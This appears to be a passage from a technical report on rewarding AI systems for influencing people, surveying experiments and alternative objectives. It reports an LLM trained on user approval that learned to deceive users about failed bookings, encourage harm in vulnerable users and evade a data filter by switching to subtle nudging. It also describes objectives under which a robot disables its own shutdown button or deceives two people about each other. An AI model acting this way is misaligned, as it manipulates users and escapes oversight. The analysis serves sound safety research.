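| Points to the real imposter | +0.45 | −0.15 | 0.446 nats |
| Points to the innocent player | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0.446 nats |

A reward based on the first column of numbers encourages speakers to expose the imposter, and one based on the second encourages them to frame the innocent player. The KL reward is the same for both messages.

Like reward shaping based on differences in value, a directional reward such as those in the table gives no net reward for moving someone back and forth. It is also less affected by random variation. If a language model's second vote differs from its first by chance, the effects on the speaker's reward cancel out on average, as long as both directions are equally likely. A KL divergence estimated from the same votes would count every chance difference as influence.

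But someone has to choose the direction of a directional reward. In Among Us, the program records who the imposter is, but a bank may not know which choice is best for a customer. These two experiments therefore can't show whether a KL reward would lead an agent to inform or mislead people.

### Robots that influence people

Among the studies with real people, the closest to a direct influence reward is the driving experiment described earlier, in which people gradually stopped giving way to an autonomous car. It first appeared in Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. The car's reward at each step was

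$$r=-v_H-10\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{collision}\},$$

where $v_H$ is the speed of the human's car and the second term subtracts 10 for a collision. The car had no destination of its own to reach. It gained by slowing the human down, so influence was its goal. But the reward measures speed rather than a change in speed, so the car would have earned just as much from somebody who already drove slowly.

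The car's loss of influence supports the idea that repeated contact can protect people. But the car didn't learn from the drivers, and a more adaptable influencer could respond to what the drivers had learned. Sagheb and colleagues tested several ways to make a robot harder to predict. The most successful gave the robot an extra reward for keeping people uncertain about whether it wanted to avoid a collision. The researchers acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people.

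They tried this version with 11 people who walked across a room while a drone crossed their path. Each person met an ordinary drone 25 times and an unpredictable one 25 times. The ordinary drone always gave way at the same distance, while the unpredictable one sometimes waited until the person was very close and sometimes gave way earlier. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, which the researchers took as a sign of greater influence. Their statistical test treated hundreds of crossings by the same few people as separate observations, so the result is less certain than it looks. They also expected people to push past the ordinary drone more over time, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

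As in the drone experiment, a savings assistant that plans ahead might become less predictable when customers learn its habits. Customers who can't tell which warnings are serious may keep paying attention to all of them.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, used a divergence between human action distributions for a different purpose. Their robot wants to know what a person is trying to do. If someone is mixing batter, they could be making pancakes or muffins. Once they have to choose between a frying pan and a muffin tin, the next action reveals the answer. The robot scores each situation $s$ by how much the possible goals disagree about that action:

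$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s),\,\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

For each goal $g_i$, $\bar\pi_{g_i}$ is the average action distribution of someone pursuing it, and $D$ is a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The robot plans its actions to bring about situations with a high score while also making progress on the task, so it can help with the right recipe sooner.

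An influence reward compares what the same person does with and without the influence. This robot compares what people with different goals would do in the same situation and treats the person's goal as fixed, so it gains by learning what a person wants instead of changing it. The method can still be harmful. Ghose and colleagues also used it in hide-and-seek, where revealing the person's strategy helps the robot catch them.

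Another robot was designed to make a lasting improvement in how people behave. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) studied people learning to control a robot arm remotely. A beginner may not realise, for example, that the arm takes time to respond. The researchers used recordings of people's actions to model how their understanding changes with experience, and the robot used this model to choose movements that would correct mistakes. In a user study, the robot helped people become better operators.

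An influence reward with an earlier-policy baseline would credit the robot for this lasting change, but also for teaching the operator something false. Tian and colleagues' teaching reward depended on whether the operator's understanding came closer to how the arm really works.

### Training on people's approval

Most commercial AI systems don't earn a reward just for changing someone's behaviour, but they may learn from how people respond. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a language model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct,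 a small model that already had safety training.

They tested four situations:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and tended to approve of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who asked for a booking couldn't see that the booking system had failed. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk them out of it.
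- Undecided users asked whether to try something risky, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. The simulation gave them a good experience if they did, which led to better ratings later. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
- Users who asked political questions gave better ratings to answers they agreed with. The model learned to agree strongly, even with support for violence.

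These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model almost never showed them outside the third situation. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to write manipulative messages when the reward favours them, including messages that earlier safety training was supposed to prevent. But the researchers instructed the simulated users to give feedback that a model could exploit, and made the risky choices turn out well, so the results don't show how often real people would respond this way.

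The most worrying result is that the model learned to target vulnerable users. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and the model could read notes about each user's personality. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving the others ordinary, sensible advice. When the researchers wrote two nearly identical requests for help with anger, the model advised the user described as independent to look for its causes, but told the one described as gullible to make his wife more submissive and his staff more afraid of him.

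The earlier arithmetic showed that an influencer measured by KL divergence has a similar incentive to look for suggestible people, and this experiment shows that a small language model can learn to find them. The notes made this easier by describing users' personalities plainly. In further tests, where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn to distinguish them from the others by arbitrary traits, small differences in their first message, or what they said next, though it made more mistakes in some of these tests.

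Standard evaluations mostly missed the problem. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after learning to target the vulnerable 2% of users. The score rose to 0.21 when all users rewarded harmful encouragement. Adding ordinary safety examples during that training lowered the score to 0.06, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine conversations like those used in training, because a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

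The researchers also asked another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched to a different form of manipulation. It stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking. In one conversation, the booking system had just failed, and the user was worried about subtitles at a film festival. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer before buying a ticket, which would sound reasonable to a user who didn't know about the failure.

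When the researchers gave models a private space for reasoning, some of the reasoning was consistent with a plan to manipulate users. More often, the models justified whatever training had encouraged. Written reasoning may therefore not reliably show whether a model intends to manipulate someone.

Rewarding approval and rewarding influence can encourage opposite behaviour. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of taking a drug. A KL influence reward would give a model only 0.071 nats for raising that chance to 99%, but 0.511 for lowering it to 50%, so it would favour the better advice in this case. It would also give 0.511 nats for raising a committed non-user's chance of taking the drug from 10% to 50%. Moving an undecided user from 50% to 90% would give 0.368 nats, and this is much like what the model learned to do when users asked about risky choices. These figures are illustrative and don't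 come from the experiment.

Researchers can also train a system on real people's responses with a more useful goal. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants chose between sets of exercises, and a trained policy decided what kind of AI help to give them. The policy was trained to improve either the accuracy of their decisions or how much they learned about the task. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the trained policies or a baseline policy. A similar experiment could test a KL influence reward on low-stakes choices, using the choices of a randomly selected group that receives no help as the baseline.

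### How persuasive AI already is

An influence reward is more dangerous if the AI can change what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. They instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, but didn't train them on how people responded.

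In the first experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and had prepared for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

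The AI's advantage appears to come largely from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took around 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Providing more information doesn't look like manipulation in itself, although a large amount of true information can mislead if the AI leaves out everything on the other side.

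Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Comparing these people with their own earlier views would give an infinite KL divergence, because none of them supported the policy before. A better baseline is the share who would have changed sides after the neutral chat. Using the human persuaders as the baseline instead gives a divergence of between 0.04 and 0.14 nats. This range is calculated from the reported percentages and is not a result in the paper. It concerns stated opinions rather than actions, and a group average can hide changes in individuals.

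The last experiment measured an action with a real cost, donating to the charity Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. For small changes in probability, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If the AI also raised the probability of donating by three times as much as the canvassers did, and both increases were small, it would earn roughly nine times the KL reward. An influence reward would therefore strongly favour more persuasive methods.

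These results show that an AI can influence people without being specially trained to. But the AI didn't choose which policies or charity to argue for, whereas a system trained to influence people would choose the direction in which to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI with people who were trying to persuade, so their results don't show whether dishonest messages would have worked better than honest ones.

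In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to discuss an everyday problem with a manipulative AI that had a hidden, harmful objective. Some used an ordinary chat window. Others used an interface that labelled tactics such as flattery and false urgency, explained how they worked and identified the AI's possible hidden incentives. People who saw these explanations shifted their beliefs towards the AI's objective 78% less than those who didn't. They also rated the AI as less ethical and less reliable.

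The main outcome was a change in rated beliefs, which can't be converted into a KL divergence between action distributions. Both groups talked to a manipulative AI, so the comparison measures how well the explanations worked, not how much more persuasive manipulation is than honest advice.

Still, the result supports the view that people resist manipulation better when they can recognise it. Smith and colleagues made the AI subtler for their main experiment because some people in early interviews had noticed the manipulation without any help. An AI trained on an influence reward might also become subtler, since tactics people don't notice would earn it more reward. Similarly, the booking assistant learned to nudge people instead of lying when a filter removed its lies from the training data.

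## Changing the objective to remove the incentive

Filtering the training data leaves the reward unchanged. A designer could instead change the reward, for example by counting only influence that helps people, penalising influence, or rewarding the AI when people have more control over what happens to them. None of these changes rules out manipulation, but they fail in different situations.

### Rewarding influence that helps the target

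Wang and colleagues, who wanted groups of artificial agents to explore better, proposed a measure of influence in 2020 that takes account of how well the target does. Their value of interaction is the amount by which one agent's actions change another's expected return, meaning the total reward the other agent can expect from then on. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, adapted it to score a single action:

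$$VI_{i\to j}=Q_j(s,a^i,a^j)-\sum_{\tilde a^i}\pi^i(\tilde a^i)\,Q_j(s,\tilde a^i,a^j)$$

$Q_j$ is the target's expected return when the influencer takes action $a^i$ and the target takes action $a^j$ at the same time. The sum averages this return over what the influencer usually does, so it plays the same role as the marginal baseline.

In the savings example, suppose again that keeping the plan is worth 1 to the customer, switching funds 0.5 and selling everything 0. The customer chooses after reading the message, so the choice counts towards their return. The customer's expected return is 0.945 after silence, 0.845 after a fee comparison and 0.745 after a crash warning. With the assistant's usual mixture of messages the average is 0.87, so silence scores +0.075, the fee comparison −0.025 and the crash warning −0.125. The KL reward gives the reverse order.

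The formula makes these scores add up to zero when we weight them by how often the assistant sends each message, whatever the messages are. An assistant that always gave perfect advice would therefore score zero, the same problem that the marginal baseline causes for the KL reward. Zhou and colleagues update their baseline only periodically, using data from several earlier episodes, so an agent that improves can earn some reward before the next update. A no-contact baseline would avoid the problem, if the bank can estimate it.

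Kölle and colleagues combine several kinds of influence in the general formula behind their PIMAEX reward. The influencer $j$ earns

$$r_j=\sum_{k\neq j}\big[\alpha\,PI_{j\to k}+\beta\,PI_{j\to k}\,r_k+\gamma\,VI_{j\to k}\big],$$

where $PI$ is influence on the target's policy, measured by KL divergence or pointwise mutual information, $VI$ is influence on the target's expected return, and $r_k$ is the target's own reward. The first term is the original influence reward and the last resembles Wang and colleagues' measure. The middle term is new. It gives the influencer a share of the target's reward in proportion to its influence on the target.

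This sounds like a way to pay only for helpful influence, but whether it works depends on the measure of influence. These are the scores for the savings assistant, using the marginal baseline and the same values for the customer's choices:

| Message | KL divergence alone | Change in customer's expected value | KL × customer's expected value | Pointwise measure × value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
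| Silence | 0.048 | +0.075 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Fee comparison | 0.100 | −0.025 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| Crash warning | 0.130 | −0.125 | 0.097 | −0.113 |

With KL divergence, the crash warning still earns the most reward. It makes the customer worse off, but the customer's expected value afterwards is still positive, and the formula multiplies the divergence by that value rather than by the change in it.

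Pointwise mutual information gives the right order here because it is negative when a customer keeps the plan despite a crash warning, so the assistant loses reward when that customer does well. Kölle and colleagues expect this to encourage constructive influence.

But the result depends on where the scale of values starts. If we add 10 to the value of every choice, the customer's preferences stay the same, but the last column becomes 0.57 for silence, 1.01 for the fee comparison and 1.19 for the crash warning, so the warning has the highest score again. Value influence doesn't have this problem because it subtracts one expected value from another, so the 10 cancels.

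The PIMAEX reward also defines what is good for the target broadly, because $r_k$ includes a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states as well as the reward from the environment. The bonus makes sense for agents that have to explore, but a customer who has never sold everything before wouldn't necessarily gain from doing so.

### Repaying help and harm

Zhou and colleagues consider the KL reward of limited use for encouraging cooperation, because it doesn't distinguish changes that improve anyone's return from other changes. Their alternative is an agent called a Reciprocator, which keeps a balance of what another agent has done for it and what it has done in return:

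$$B(t)=B(t-1)+VI_{\text{other}\to\text{self}}-VI_{\text{self}\to\text{other}}$$

At each step, its extra reward is the previous balance multiplied by its own influence on the other agent's return:

$$r(t)=B(t-1)\times VI_{\text{self}\to\text{other}}$$

In one of the test games, two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins in those colours. An agent gains one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. For simplicity, suppose that the baselines are zero and nothing else changes. If the other agent takes the Reciprocator's coin, the balance falls to −2. If the Reciprocator then takes one of the other agent's coins, its influence is also −2, so it earns a bonus of $(-2)\times(-2)=4$ and the balance returns to zero. After a favour, the balance is positive, and so is the Reciprocator's influence when it returns the favour, so it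 earns a bonus for doing so.

The other agent is also learning, so it should eventually avoid actions that bring retaliation. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led even purely self-interested agents to cooperate. Taking the baseline from several earlier episodes also helps, because an opponent could otherwise shift it quickly by changing its own behaviour.

This reward suits the savings assistant poorly because it rewards harming people whenever the balance is negative. A customer who moves most of their money to another bank lowers the assistant's expected return, and the assistant would then earn a bonus for making that customer worse off. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to "manipulate the opponent's Q-values", the opponent's estimates of what each action is worth. The method can produce cooperation between two programs playing for coins, but when one side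 is a person, it gives the AI a reason to punish them for leaving.

### Measuring whether a person has gained

In the coin game, every agent can see all the rewards. A bank can't look up a customer's reward, so it has to estimate the gain. The easiest evidence to collect is what customers say and do after talking to the assistant.

An assistant can change that evidence without helping anyone. Suppose the crash warning also convinces customers who sell that they have escaped a disaster, so they rate selling at 1 instead of 0. The expected rating after a warning rises from 0.745 to 0.955, slightly above the 0.945 for silence. The warning now has the highest value influence of the three messages, although its effect on the customer's finances has not changed. An assistant rewarded for influence "that helps" would have an incentive to frighten people and then reassure them that they did the right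 thing.

Account balances are harder to change by talking, but they don't show why the customer wanted the money. Someone who sells at a loss to pay for urgent medical treatment may have made a good choice. The bank could also ask customers again years later, but the assistant may have had all that time to influence their answers.

### Penalising influence instead

If benefits are too hard to measure, a designer could give up on rewarding influence and subtract it. The assistant then earns its task reward minus a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the customer's behaviour from the no-contact baseline:

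$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

If a customer has a sound plan, saying nothing incurs no penalty and earns the highest task reward, so the assistant leaves the customer alone whatever the penalty's weight.

The penalty works less well when the customer needs to know something. A truthful warning about fraud, as in the earlier example, changes the probabilities of keeping and withdrawing the money from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a divergence of 1.758 nats. If withdrawing is worth 1 and keeping is worth 0, the warning raises the task reward by 0.8, so the assistant sends it only if $\beta$ is below about 0.455.

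Suppose a greedy assistant earns a commission worth 3 whenever a customer withdraws, and can invent a fraud in a sound fund. The lie raises its task reward by 2.4, so the penalty stops it only if its weight $\beta$ is above about 1.37. A weight that high would also stop a helpful assistant from telling the truth, because the penalty is the same for both messages.

The penalty is the same for teaching as for manipulation. An assistant that explains budgeting so well that a customer goes from saving in five months out of ten to saving in nine gets the same penalty as one that achieves this change by inventing a deadline.

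A no-contact baseline can even penalise an assistant for keeping someone's behaviour the same. Suppose a scammer is about to persuade a customer to withdraw their savings, so that without the assistant the probabilities of keeping and withdrawing the money would be (0.1, 0.9). The assistant exposes the scam and the customer stays at (0.9, 0.1). The penalty applies to a divergence of 1.758 nats, because the customer would have behaved very differently if the assistant had said nothing. An earlier-policy baseline does not penalise exposing the scam, but it penalises any later change in the customer's behaviour, whatever caused it, so the assistant gains by discouraging them from learning from anyone.

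The penalty discourages extreme changes, which an influence reward encourages, but it does little about small changes with large consequences, such as doubling a 1% monthly chance of an irreversible sale.

### Comparing with how preferences would have changed anyway

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show people. One that plans ahead can gain by shifting a user's preferences towards content that is easier to supply. Penalising every change in preferences would be too broad, because people's preferences also change without any AI. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the changes a recommender system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

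Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate, rather than trying to define a bad shift. Their crudest option is to compare users' later preferences with their initial ones. A better option uses natural shifts, which are the changes that would have happened without a recommender. They approximate these by estimating how preferences would have changed if the recommender had chosen content at random.

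In their model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a list of numbers $u_t$, each item of content is another list $x_t$, and the value of the item to the user is the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$. The distance between the preferences a policy $\pi$ produces and the safe ones is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Suppose the savings assistant also recommends articles. After a year, a customer values each article about market crashes at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 without the assistant's selection. Each such article the customer reads adds 0.7 to the distance. The penalty is therefore large when a system recommends things people like only because it has changed their preferences.

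The sum includes only the items people choose. If the same customer has lost interest in articles about budgeting, but the assistant never recommends any, that change adds nothing to the sum. The terms can also be negative, so a shift in one direction can partly offset a shift in another. Carroll and colleagues say other measures of distance could easily replace this one.

Estimating the natural shift requires a model of how each person's preferences develop. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to simulate the same users with a different recommender. This assumes that we know how preferences lead to choices, and that the records cover enough different recommenders. In a simulated environment, the model predicted preference shifts almost as well as the true rules did. On their measure of unwanted shifts, a recommender trained to maximise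 long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that optimised only for the next choice. That one did 40% worse than a recommender with the penalty, which still produced engagement.

These are simulated users, so the results show that the method can work when its assumptions roughly hold. What counts as natural is also debatable. An assistant that picked at random from silence, fee comparisons and crash warnings would send a warning a third of the time, and a year of that would affect a customer. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some safe policies. For example, it might penalise an assistant for teaching a customer to budget if the customer wouldn't have learned otherwise.

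### Removing the reward for one route

A penalty discourages an effect however it comes about. *Path-specific objectives* instead leave one route to the reward out of the calculation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this idea to "delicate state", which means parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, that are too subtle to assign a value to but that an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end.

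The paper illustrates this with a person standing on a path beside a river. The agent can take a long route for a small reward, or shove the person into the river and take the short route. An ordinary optimal agent shoves the person. The path-specific agent instead chooses its actions as though the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. In that calculation, shoving the person doesn't open the short route, so the agent takes the long one. It can still respond to where the person really is, so it takes the short route if the person happens to be out of the way.

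A bank whose assistant earns a commission on sales could treat a customer's beliefs as delicate. It would then calculate the commission as if the assistant's message had not changed those beliefs. Sending the crash warning would leave the calculated chance of a sale at 1%, so the assistant would gain nothing from it.

The assistant's message affects the influence reward only through the customer's reaction. A path-specific objective would calculate that reward as if the customer didn't react, so the divergence would always be zero. Path-specific objectives are therefore useful for assistants that have another task, but they can't produce a harmless version of an influence reward.

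They also remove the incentive to manipulate without adding a reason not to. If a frightening message is quicker to write than a careful one, the assistant may send it to save effort. Similarly, in the river example, an agent that sometimes acts at random during training will occasionally shove the person by accident and then take the short route. An assistant that gets no credit for changing beliefs also gets none for correcting a false one, so this approach discourages teaching too, though less strongly than a penalty does.

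### Learning what someone wants without changing it

Some AI systems learn their goals by asking people, which creates an incentive of its own. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child would get a reward of 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal the parent names.

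If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable. The agent can raise its reward by steering what it learns, and it will even accept a loss to do so. Suppose the child loses half a point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. A child who already wanted to be a banker, or a doctor, would lose that half point for nothing. But a child who can rig the answer gets 9.5 points by asking the mother and only 1 by asking the father.

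A process is unriggable if the agent's choices don't affect, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent in an unriggable process can still have an incentive to change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess and plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it ends up being rewarded if white wins, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

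The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which they define by the equation

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's experience can only help it find out which environment it is in. This would hold if both parents were certain to agree, since asking either would then reveal a fact that was already settled.

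An uninfluenceable savings assistant would have no reason to ask "do you want to sell?" just after a crash warning, because the answer wouldn't change what it was supposed to do. But the definition assumes there is a settled fact about what the customer wants, and Byrnes's objection to definitions of manipulation was that people's goals often aren't settled. The definition also protects only the choice of goal. If the customer really wants the highest possible balance at 65, an assistant with that goal could still lie to them about their fund if it thought the lie would increase the balance.

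### Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

These repairs all rely on somebody's preferences, and when an AI can change those preferences, the designer has to decide which ones count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for studying this choice. It adds a cognitive state, $\theta$, to the usual model of reinforcement learning. This state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$.

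In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but once he is a believer he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, and they call such cases normatively ambiguous.

One way to score the system is to let Bob judge each moment as he is at that moment:

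$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first exposure scores −100, because the natural Bob dislikes it, and each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that plans at least that far ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement in effect use this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

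The other obvious choice is to let the initial Bob judge everything, which replaces $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. The system then leaves the natural Bob alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, it keeps him that way, even if he might otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If a therapy chatbot learned a client's preferences at the first session, when the client endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might keep encouraging those patterns after the client would otherwise have begun to doubt them.

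A person's initial preferences can also be a poor guide to the life they will later be happy with. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but has never pursued it, and he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his present ambition would motivate him to become a poet.

Planning less far ahead reduces some of these incentives, because the system has less time to collect reward from a person it has changed. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps only partly, because it can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

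The same difficulty arises with the savings assistant. Suppose a year of crash warnings makes a calm investor nervous and grateful for every warning. Suppose another customer gambles away spare money until a year of patient advice turns them into an equally grateful saver. In both cases the earlier self would have objected and the later self approves. Most people would trust the investor's earlier self and the gambler's later self, but a formula that contains only the two sets of preferences can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

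They compared eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that it allowed only inaction in many situations. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves. That hope is reasonable for an assistant that has learned ordinary standards of decency, but it gives little support for trying to fix the influence reward by adding one more term.

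### Rewarding the person's influence

An influence reward increases with the AI's control over a person. Some researchers have proposed the opposite, an AI that gains when the person has more control over the world. The original proposal is to maximise empowerment, but the person's instead of the AI's:

$$\mathcal{E}_h=\max_{\pi_h}I(a_h;s'),$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $s'$ is the resulting state. The AI doesn't need to know what the person wants, because more control is useful for many goals.

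Empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers approximate it. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe two approximations in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how varied the final states would be if the person acted at random. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained a network to represent states so that the mutual information is easier to approximate.

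If the savings customer has three choices that reliably lead to different results, their empowerment is $\ln 3$, or 1.099 nats. Closing the account they might sell through would reduce their empowerment to $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. An assistant rewarded for the customer's empowerment would therefore keep the account open, whereas the reversed KL reward for closing it would be unlimited.

But empowerment is a maximum over everything the customer *could* do, so it stays at 1.099 nats even if a crash warning makes them certain to sell. The measure protects people's options but doesn't account for how they choose between them, which is where most manipulation happens.

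Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related measure in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). An AI is corrigible if people can correct it, and Turner's measure is the largest possible mutual information between the person's policy now and the AI's policy at some later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\pi^{H})}I\big(\pi^{H};\pi^{AI}_{n}\big)$$

The maximum is over the ways a person's policy might vary. If a customer can instruct the assistant to stay silent, compare fees or send warnings, and it reliably obeys, the measure is again $\ln 3$. If it ignores all instructions, the measure is zero. An AI rewarded for a high value would have a reason to stay open to correction.

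The formula has two gaps. An assistant that persuaded its customers never to give a new instruction could keep the same score, as long as it would have obeyed one. Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the instructions mean. An assistant that sends warnings when asked for silence and stays silent when asked for warnings would score as well as an obedient one, because its behavior is just as predictable from its instructions.

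### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham tried to close the gap between what people could do and what they would actually achieve. Their 2025 measure of a person's power in situation $s$ is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $g$ is a goal the person might have, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability of reaching it, given how people with that goal really behave and what the AI will do. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which makes reliable results count for more. With $\zeta=2$, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has none.

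Unlike empowerment, this measure falls if an AI causes people to make mistakes. Suppose the customer might want to keep the plan, switch or sell, and can reliably do any of them. Their power is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. If crash warnings mean that a customer who wants to keep the plan succeeds only 70% of the time, the customer's power drops to $\log_2(0.49+1+1)$, or 1.316 bits, so the assistant loses by sending them. But it loses nothing if the warnings only change what the customer wants, such as from keeping the plan to selling, because the sum gives every possible goal the same weight, whether or not the customer has it.

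The robot's reward combines everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least. With the authors' preferred setting, if the robot takes away a person's last choice between two options, it can't make up for that by giving any amount of power to one other person who already has such a choice.

Heitzig and Potham derived some attractive behaviour from this objective. Their robot offers people fewer options when more would confuse them, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. It also asks for confirmation, and in one simple case, where people choose the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice before acting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses slightly different formulas, which lead the robot to ask once.

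The 2025 paper also includes a small learning experiment in which a simulated human stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know where the human wanted to go learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The result resembles the one in which Jaques and colleagues' agent let another agent out of a box, and it has a similar limit, because the robot had no way to deceive the human.

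Other results look more paternalistic. If someone could use a pill to enter a permanent coma, a far-sighted robot would provide it only if the person was very unlikely to take it. With the example's parameter values, the chance of taking it at each step would have to be below about one in a million. A savings assistant with this objective might likewise hide an irreversible option from customers who would use it. In most cases, the robot also lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

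### How false beliefs can raise measured power

Heitzig and Potham warn in both papers that their robot might manipulate people's beliefs about each other. In the 2025 paper, they work through a case with two fully rational people who each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3.

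Each person does best by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. Cooperating with a defector raises their chance from 1/6 to 1/3, and defecting against a cooperator raises it from 3/4 to 1. So if both have correct expectations, one cooperates and the other defects. The robot can't change these chances, but in this example it can choose what each person believes the other will do. The rewards below are this report's own calculations, using the parameter values from the locked-door experiment. Values closer to zero are better.

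| What they believe | What they do | Chances of success | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | One cooperates, one defects | 1/3 and 1 | −12.6 |
| Both expect the other to cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 each | −110 |
| Both expect the other to defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 each | −4.0 |

The robot earns the most by convincing each person that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, so both are wrong about each other. If only one of them learned the truth, that person would defect and leave the other with a chance of 1/3, so the robot would also have a reason to keep them from finding out.

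The deception raises the sum of the two people's chances of success from 1.33 to 1.5 and makes the outcome more equal, though the would-be defector's chance falls from certainty to 3/4. Heitzig and Potham say that the larger total might justify the manipulation, and that it isn't clear whether effects like this are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power. Only the would-be defector has a complaint if manipulation is defined as requiring harm to the target, but both people have one if it is defined in terms of deception.

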